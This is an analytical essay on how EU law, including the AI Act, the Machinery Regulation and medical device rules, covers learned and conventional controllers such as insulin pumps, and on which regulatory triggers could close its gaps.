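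Of the five devices, the user-built system has the poorest match between rules and hazard. It can overdose its wearer just as a commercial pump can, but nobody has to test it before use or warn its users afterwards. When Abbott's glucose sensors gave falsely low readings, the makers of commercial pumps could contact their customers, but nobody has a complete list of the people who run home-built apps. This gap has little to do with how the algorithm works, so a broader legal definition of AI would not close it.

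### Gaps

Self-tuning controllers learn from data in use but may not count as AI systems. Medical device law limits the consequences by requiring the same clinical evidence whatever the algorithm. For machines, the Machinery Regulation requires makers to prevent dangerous changes to a controller's settings. A gap remains in record-keeping. The log that the FDA requires for insulin controllers doesn't include estimates and gains, and in Europe the main provision for such logs is in a voluntary standard.

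Without a record of the gain, a maker can't connect low blood sugar to a bad estimate, which makes drift after approval hard to detect. The maker of a high-risk AI system has to monitor it after sale. From August 2028, machine makers should have similar duties for high-risk AI. Those duties wouldn't cover a self-tuning crane controller that isn't an AI system, even if its estimates drifted in the same way.

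The list of critical infrastructure omits chemical plants, refineries and steelworks, but Seveso III covers the sites that could cause the worst chemical accidents, whatever controllers they use. That leaves a gap for smaller chemical sites and for hazards unrelated to stored chemicals, such as molten metal. In those cases, a learned controller that could kill a few workers may be subject to no rule more specific than the employer's general duties.

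The Machinery Regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, but its new AI requirements are not due until 2 August 2028, a little over 18 months later. During that time, a company can sell a press driven by a frozen neural network without meeting any specific rules on training data. The move to Section B could lengthen this gap, though it did not create it. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the Commission's new requirements and can extend that by two more, so the Commission needs to adopt them by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline.

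It is also unclear whether machines benefit from the AI Act's exemption for older designs. The article granting the exemption still applies to machinery, but the new requirements will be part of machinery law, which normally applies to each machine when it is sold, however old its design. A manufacturer of industrial presses could claim the exemption, and a market authority could reasonably reject the claim. The Commission could prevent this dispute by adding a transitional rule to the new requirements.

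### Overreach

The pump with the frozen network still goes through only one assessment, so industry's main complaint, that devices must be assessed twice, is weak in its case. The Omnibus also lets smaller companies use a simplified form for technical documentation, and it requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. Some duplicated paperwork will remain until those standards exist. The European Parliament and Council themselves call the compliance burden so far "heavier than expected".

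A stronger case of overreach involves a small trained model in a tightly limited loop. Suppose the maker of the simplified pump fixes the gain K at 5 but adds a trained network that can adjust it by up to 10%. Even a badly trained network could do very little harm, because K would stay between 4.5 and 5.5. On an ordinary day, glucose would settle between about 129 and 131 mg/dL, compared with 130 at a fixed K of 5. The loop would stay stable until the wearer's sensitivity reached about 3.5 times its usual value, instead of 3.8 times without the network.

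If the network is a separate component inside the pump, the AI Act treats it sensibly. Its failure would hardly endanger anyone, so it isn't a safety component and isn't high-risk. But if the maker sells the whole dosing program as an app that is itself a medical device, the program is the product, and the test for safety components no longer matters. If the small network is enough to make the program an AI system, all the high-risk requirements apply. The Act allows exemptions for AI that poses no significant risk, but only for the uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, not for regulated products.

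Two existing provisions could reduce the burden. The Commission can limit the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal protection, and smaller companies can scale their quality management to their size. Neither provision depends on how much the trained part can affect the patient. A maker that lets a network adjust the dose by only 10% could have the same list of duties as one that lets a network choose the whole dose, although the first maker's risk assessment should be much shorter.

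For industrial boilers, the failure test prevents most overreach of this kind. If a trained model could adjust the air supply only within a range where combustion is always complete, its worst failure would waste fuel, and the Commission's draft does not count purely financial loss as endangerment. The owner would still need evidence that the limits work, but a careful engineer would want that evidence anyway.

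### Incentives to avoid the rules

The self-tuning pump and the pump with the frozen network present the same hazard, but the AI Act's duties apply only to the one with the network. That gives a maker a reason to keep the older technique, especially if the two perform about equally well. For insulin pumps the incentive is probably weak, because the Commission estimates the extra compliance cost in the tens of thousands of euros, which is small next to the cost of the clinical study that either pump would need. The same sum matters more to a small company that makes an inexpensive machine. Keeping the older technique isn't necessarily bad for safety.

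A maker might also try to avoid having an AI system classified as a safety component by describing its function as performance optimisation. This would not work for most controllers, because a controller whose failure endangers people is a safety component whatever its maker calls it. It could work for a system that only adds protection, such as an AI program that reduces a burner's output when it detects unusual vibration. If the program fails, the burner is no more dangerous than one without it, so the classification depends on the program's intended purpose, which the maker could say is to reduce maintenance costs. But sales material also counts as evidence of intended purpose, so the maker could not advertise the program as a safety feature.

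Companies gain the most from freezing a design, because doing so preserves the exemption for models first sold before August 2028. If a company retrains the network in an exempt pump and finds that the new version doses teenagers better, releasing it in the EU could end the exemption. Device law would still require the company to correct a dangerous fault, and a minor correction would not end the exemption. The incentive therefore mainly discourages improvements that would help patients but aren't strictly required for safety.

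These incentives follow from the wording of the law, but companies may not act on them. Most of the effects can't be observed yet because the high-risk rules for products are still about twenty months away. An existing preference for older techniques would be weak evidence of the law's influence, because PID control dominated industry long before the AI Act. Medtronic and Tandem don't mention AI in their summaries for the FDA, but that isn't evidence of avoidance because leaving it out didn't spare them any legal burden.

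Better evidence should become available after August 2028, when researchers could compare the software versions of the same pump in Europe and the US. If makers regularly released retrained networks to American users but left Europeans on versions from before the deadline, the exemption would be a likely cause, though researchers would first have to rule out slower review by European notified bodies.

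## What are the arguments, and what other lines could the law draw?

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that an automated insulin pump needs an outside check before sale. They disagree about whether an AI law should add to the duties in product safety law, and about which controllers any added duties should cover.

### The case for AI duties

Supporters of coverage argue that a learned controller's behaviour is hard to predict from its design. An engineer who knows a PID controller's three gains and has a model of the process can calculate how the loop will respond. A trained network may have thousands of weights, none of which means anything on its own. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, argue that the central risks of medical machine learning come from how models handle change. The right output for a given input can change (concept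 drift), as when a patient switches to a faster insulin and needs different doses at the same glucose level. The inputs can start to differ from the training data (covariate shift). The model can also be unstable, with a small change producing a large error. Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown* quotes the researchers' warning about "subtle, often unrecognized parametric updates".

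Conventional controllers can fail in similar ways. The simplified pump's formula had only one gain, yet the loop diverged when the wearer became four times as sensitive to insulin, which was concept drift without any machine learning. Boeing's engineers could read every line of MCAS, but it still failed. Supporters can answer that a readable design still helps a careful reviewer. Anyone who studied the MCAS rule could have noticed that it relied on one sensor, whereas nobody can find such a flaw by reading a network's weights. This is a good reason to demand more evidence when nobody can work out what a controller will do, but a weaker reason to cover every trained controller, because engineers can verify some small networks.

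Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), by Hannah van Kolfschooten, Barry Solaiman and Daria Onitiu, argues that device law doesn't fully deal with biased training data or unequal results between groups of patients. COCIR, a European trade association for medical technology, criticises most of the draft AI Act in *Impact of proposed AIA on patients, clinicians, and medical device industry*, but accepts that the draft filled a gap on data.

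A clinical trial can easily miss a failure in a small group. Suppose a company tests a trained insulin controller for three months on 190 adults and 10 teenagers, and nobody has a severe low. By the 3/n rule, the true rate among adults is probably below about 6 per 100 person-years. Among the teenagers it could be as high as 120, because ten people contribute only 2.5 person-years in three months. The training records would at least show whether the network learned from many teenagers' data.

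Engineers also use data from particular patients to choose the starting doses and gains of conventional pumps, and the AI Act's data rules probably don't apply to those pumps. But a clinician can often correct a conventional pump by changing a few settings whose meaning is known, whereas a network may fail only in an unusual combination of circumstances, such as when a teenager exercises late in the evening, and have no setting that corrects the failure.

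Someone also has to check that the data meet the rules. During the debate on the Omnibus, BSI (2026), a British standards company that also works as a notified body, asked legislators to restore references in Article 43(3) that let notified bodies assess training, validation and test data. A reviewer who can't examine the data has to rely on the manufacturer's description.

Supporters also want records and human oversight, because many problems appear only once a hospital or plant starts using a device. Health Action International points out that the AI Act places duties, including monitoring and training, on hospitals as well as manufacturers, while device law focuses on manufacturers. Stephen Gilbert, professor of medical device regulatory science at the Dresden University of Technology, told Medical Device Network that the Act's human oversight requirements are "completely needed".

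Records matter to injured people too. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* notes that the AI Act largely leaves civil liability to other laws, such as the new Product Liability Directive. Under that directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but not a log that the device never made.

None of this depends on machine learning. A log of settings is more useful for a pump that tunes itself than for one that runs a frozen network, yet the Act probably covers only the second. Nobody can approve every dose in either pump. Supporters reply that sector law could require such logs from every controller, but European law doesn't yet do so. Health Action International adds that patients need these safeguards now. Legislators weakened that argument somewhat in July 2026, when they postponed the Act's duties for medical devices to August 2028.

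Health Action International also argues that splitting AI rules between sectors would produce inconsistent standards. The Omnibus has already split them to some extent. The Act's data rules will apply directly to a trained controller in a gas burner but not to one in a metal press, though either could kill someone.

Identical rules can still protect people unequally. For example, a rule that an operator must always be able to stop the machine suits a press but not a ventilator. A general law can avoid this by requiring a safe fallback and letting each sector define it, which is roughly how the AI Act treats oversight. Even so, a general law may not be enough. *AI Robotics in Healthcare* concludes that in many situations where health and care services use AI, neither device law nor the AI Act adequately addresses the risks to patients.

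### The case for product safety law

People who would leave controllers to product safety law argue that danger depends on what a device can do. In Citeline's *EU Regulating AI ‘Like A Microwave’*, a computer scientist criticises the draft AI Act for focusing on the AI product instead of its output. MCAS fits this view, because it was written by hand yet was far more dangerous than the learned controller at Yokkaichi.

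How engineers built a controller still affects how confident anyone can be about what it will do. In the petrol tank example, the owner needed a better safety system for a learned controller because four years without a failure couldn't show that it failed as rarely as once in ten years. But a new hand-written controller with the same record would leave much the same doubt. The amount of evidence matters in both cases, and product safety law can require that evidence without defining AI.

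*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* argues instead that the Act already classifies medical AI by its purpose, autonomy and effect on patients, whatever the machine-learning technique. This fairly describes how the Act separates high-risk AI from other AI. But the classification applies only to AI systems, so a self-tuning pump can fall outside the Act regardless of its effect on patients.

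Sector reviewers also know the hazards. An insulin pump reviewer knows that nobody can take back a dose, so a safety monitor has to act well before glucose is low. *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* (2025), from Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, says the association's members already certify AI products under existing supervision.

A reviewer can know the hazard and still not be qualified to judge how a network was trained. Christian Espinosa, whose company helps device makers with cybersecurity rules, told Medical Device Network that evaluating AI is a difficult skill and that the European Commission may be assuming too much about how ready notified bodies are. Some bodies already turn away products they aren't qualified to assess. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, which summarises Commission survey results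 from August 2025, attributes 26% of refusals to applications outside a body's designation.

These specialists still review medical devices under the AI Act, because the same notified body checks a device against both the Act and medical device law. Their expertise is therefore a better argument for writing AI requirements into device law than for having no AI requirements.

### What double review costs

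Many of the cost and delay figures that both sides use come from interested parties or cover much more than controllers. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, puts the cost of compliance at about €29,300 a year for each AI system. That is close to the €29,277 estimated in a 2021 study for the European Commission, before the Act's text was final. It is also within the Commission range that ZVEI cites for companies able to use their existing systems, though the figure and the range may not count the same costs.

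A sum of that size matters much more to some companies than to others. A company with 10,000 pump users would pay about €3 a year per user. One that sells 50 specialised gas burners a year would have to recover almost €600 on each burner.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly provided more time. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) had gone further, comparing the draft's requirements with those for nuclear power plants and predicting that safety-critical AI in healthcare would become nearly impossible in the EU. That prediction looks exaggerated for automated insulin pumps, whose makers already have to run clinical studies and submit every design to a notified body.

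Gilbert expects much less disruption. In January 2025, according to Clinical Trials Arena, he told a conference that companies already complying with device law could expect "more of the same". He later told Medical Device Network that responsible companies were already doing most of what the Act requires. If he is right, coverage would create little extra work for a responsible company, but it would also bring little benefit to its patients, apart from the rules on oversight and transparency that he considers important. Less careful companies would have more work to do, and their patients would benefit more.

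Delay is a bigger concern for patients than paperwork. IPN reports that 60% of notified bodies take an average of 13 to 18 months to certify a quality system and a product together, and another 29% take 19 to 24 months. The manufacturer has the file for 58% of that time. If certification takes 18 months, the notified body's share is about seven and a half months. If AI questions added a fifth to that share, the device would reach patients roughly six weeks later. The delay could be longer if companies struggled with the new documents and submitted incomplete applications, which account for 39% of refusals.

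COCIR, a trade association, forecast that assessments of AI devices would take three times as long in the EU under the draft Act as in the US. Nobody can test that forecast until the high-risk rules start. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* cites MedTech Europe's estimate that AI could save 400,000 lives a year, but that estimate covers AI across healthcare and doesn't show how many people a six-week delay would harm. Such a delay would probably harm very few people if the device were a network that doses almost exactly like an existing algorithm.

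Notified bodies have been catching up with their work under device law. Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission funded, counts the applications and certificates since the MDR's first notified bodies began work:

| Date | Applications | Certificates | Certificates per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
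| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 37 |
| October 2025 | 33,175 | 17,549 | 53 |

Notified bodies received about 5,140 applications in that year and issued about 7,050 certificates, which suggests that the pressure was easing. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure the length of the queue, because one application can lead to several certificates and some applications only concern changes.

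AI reviews could reverse that progress. Team-NB warned of a shortage of notified bodies, especially specialised ones, and of the rising cost of keeping their specialists qualified. It gave no figures and was asking for compensation for extra work. After legislators agreed on the Omnibus, Team-NB predicted bottlenecks near the deadline and a "failed implementation" for medical devices. Part of the problem is the lack of standards. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* reports the Commission's view that late standards are already pushing compliance costs above what it had planned. The €5 billion saving in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) doesn't help to measure the problem, because it covers a whole package of digital laws.

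Device law burdens manufacturers even without the AI Act. According to RAPS, a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of EU device companies had reduced their product ranges because of the complexity of device law. Moving AI requirements into that law would remove some duplication, but manufacturers would still face the procedures they already find slow.

Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* that the cost of repeat assessments often leads manufacturers to sell AI devices with a frozen model. Gilbert is one of the article's authors, and the others include an employee of the device maker Philips and a lawyer in private practice. They support predetermined change control plans but note that a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee. In an insulin pump, a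 frozen model is a disadvantage if the wearer's body changes and the controller can't adapt.

### Disputes over the definition

People can also dispute whether the definition of an AI system covers a particular controller, especially a model predictive or self-tuning one. The AI Act's terms also don't always match those of device law. Al-Faruque (2024), in *Euro Convergence*, reports that experts, including two from Philips and the TÜV-Verband, worried about conflicting terminology soon after legislators adopted the Act.

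Device law also has disputes over definitions. The European Commission staff paper *Cost-savings* (2025) says that notified bodies have no agreed criteria for a "substantial" change to a device. A proposed rule would classify software partly by whether it "informs" or "drives" treatment, and Freyer and colleagues expect companies and authorities to interpret the difference inconsistently.

Still, debating whether software informs or drives treatment is more useful than debating whether dividing 0.5 by an estimate counts as inference, because it requires people to examine what happens to the patient. A lawyer and an engineer could argue about inference at length without learning anything about whether the pump is safe.

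### Five possible triggers

Most arguments for coverage concern particular duties, such as keeping logs. Many objections concern the definition that triggers those duties, so legislators could keep the duties and use a different trigger. The table shows how five possible triggers would apply to the six kinds of controller.

| Kind | Built by machine learning | Changes in use | Failure could cause serious harm | Nobody can verify it within stated limits | AI rules in sector law |
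|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | No | Depends on the device | Seldom, for a single loop | No |
| Gain-scheduled | No | No, if switching between listed settings doesn't count | Depends on the device | Seldom | No |
| Model predictive | Only if its model was learned | Only if its model changes | Depends on the device | Depends on the model | Varies by sector |
| Self-tuning | No | Yes | Depends on the device | Yes, if its settings have no sound limits | Varies by sector |
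| Frozen learned | Yes | No | Depends on the device | Often, unless it is small or tightly limited | Probably |
| Online-learning | Yes | Yes | Depends on the device | Almost always, unless tightly limited | Yes |

A law could define its scope based on how a controller was built, and cover only those produced by machine learning. This would be clearer than the AI Act's definition because it would exclude ordinary self-tuning controllers and model predictive controllers with hand-built models. A regulator could usually tell from the company's development records whether a controller was covered.

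It would miss MCAS, the X-15's adaptive controller and a self-tuning pump with no limits on its gain. Unless the law also considered danger, it would catch a neural network that only schedules household heating. Some products would be hard to classify. For example, a company could train a network, copy its outputs into a table of gains and sell a gain-scheduled controller with no network inside. Even if engineers had checked every row, the regulator would have to decide whether the table's origin still mattered.

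A trigger based on **change in use** would cover self-tuning and online-learning controllers, whose behaviour can drift away from what reviewers tested. It would miss a frozen network that a company had trained on the wrong patients, and it would cover a harmless thermostat that learns how quickly a house warms up. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's 2019 distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the central risks, because a locked model can also fail when its surroundings change. They propose continuous monitoring instead. Their argument also applies to controllers that use fixed formulas, which can't adjust to a changed patient either.

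The trigger is also harder to apply than it sounds. If a tester gave the same glucose reading to a new pump and a used one, the doses could differ even if the controller's gains had never changed, because a PID controller's integral term stores past errors. The law would have to distinguish stored errors from changed settings. The trigger would also give companies another reason to freeze their models.

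The law could cover controllers based on what could happen if they failed. It would then treat a PID formula and a neural network in the same pump alike. This test would cover MCAS, insulin pumps and the learned controller at a chemical plant, but not the heating scheduler. It would miss few dangerous controllers if regulators judged the consequences correctly.

This trigger would mostly cover conventional controllers, since PID control dominates industry, and AI duties often make no sense for them. For example, a PID loop has no training data to document. The trigger works better for general duties, such as outside review or logging, which product safety law often already requires.

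Regulators have long experience of judging consequences, but they would need a rule on whether to count safeguards. In the petrol tank example, the controller looks dangerous if the regulator ignores the safety system, and much less so if it is counted. Counting safeguards rewards good engineering, but only if someone checks that they are independent and still work.

The law could impose extra duties only when a manufacturer cannot verify a controller's behaviour within stated limits. The manufacturer would state the conditions in which the controller will work, the limits on its settings or commands, and the performance it promises. If the manufacturer could show by proof, calculation or another accepted method that the controller performs as promised throughout those conditions, no extra duties would apply. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have to provide more data, monitoring or a fallback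 controller. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI in a similar way, by whether engineers have methods that give enough assurance.

The self-tuning pump with its gain K capped at 9 would pass a stability test for sensitivities between 0.05 and 0.2. Without the cap it would fail, because a bad estimate could raise K to any value. The pump whose network can adjust a gain of 5 by up to 10% would also pass, because its multiplier would stay between −0.2 and about 0.68, which keeps the loop stable whatever the network does. A network that chose the whole dose would probably fail, since verifiers can't yet handle a detailed model of the body. This trigger therefore separates the two networks by how much each can affect the patient, which a test based on how the controller was built can't do.

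Manufacturers could also avoid the extra duties by making the controller safer, for instance by adding a cap. But they could instead base the proof on unrealistic conditions. MCAS might have passed if Boeing had been allowed to assume a correct sensor reading, and the pump with the cap of 9 is unstable if the wearer's sensitivity reaches 0.4. Reviewers would have to examine the stated conditions as carefully as the proof.

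The test would also catch some harmless or long-established systems. The heating scheduler may be impossible to verify, and a power station can have dozens of interacting PID loops that nobody has proved stable together. Legislators could reduce this problem by adding a test of consequences and accepting a long operating record as evidence. Even then, this trigger would be the hardest of the five to apply, because notified bodies would need control engineers and agreed methods, and they already complain about the cost of specialists.

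Lawmakers could put **AI requirements in each sector's law**. Each sector would still have to define which controllers its AI rules cover. Machinery law, for example, refers to "self-evolving behaviour", which may miss a neural network that performs a safety function but no longer changes after training. But a sector could write a more precise test than a general AI law can. Medical device law could also require every closed-loop treatment device to log its settings, without mentioning AI.

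This option would be fairly easy for regulators to apply once the rules existed, since one set of reviewers would use one law. Freyer and colleagues say that moving the AI rules for medical devices into device law could reduce double regulation. In *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, Hogan Lovells expects significant parts of the AI Act to reappear in device law after such a move, so the reduction might be modest. Gilbert welcomes the idea but expects a "disorderly transition" and doubts that all the requirements would arrive on time. Sector product laws would also not cover controllers that a company builds for its own chemical plant, so major-accident or workplace law would need its own rules for those.

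Legislators don't have to choose one trigger for every duty. Rules on training data make sense only for controllers that have such data, settings logs only for controllers whose settings change, and outside review wherever a failure could kill someone. The pump with the frozen network would then need data records, the self-tuning pump would need a settings log, and both would need the same outside review. Manufacturers would have to check more than one test, but each test would be relevant to the duty it triggers.
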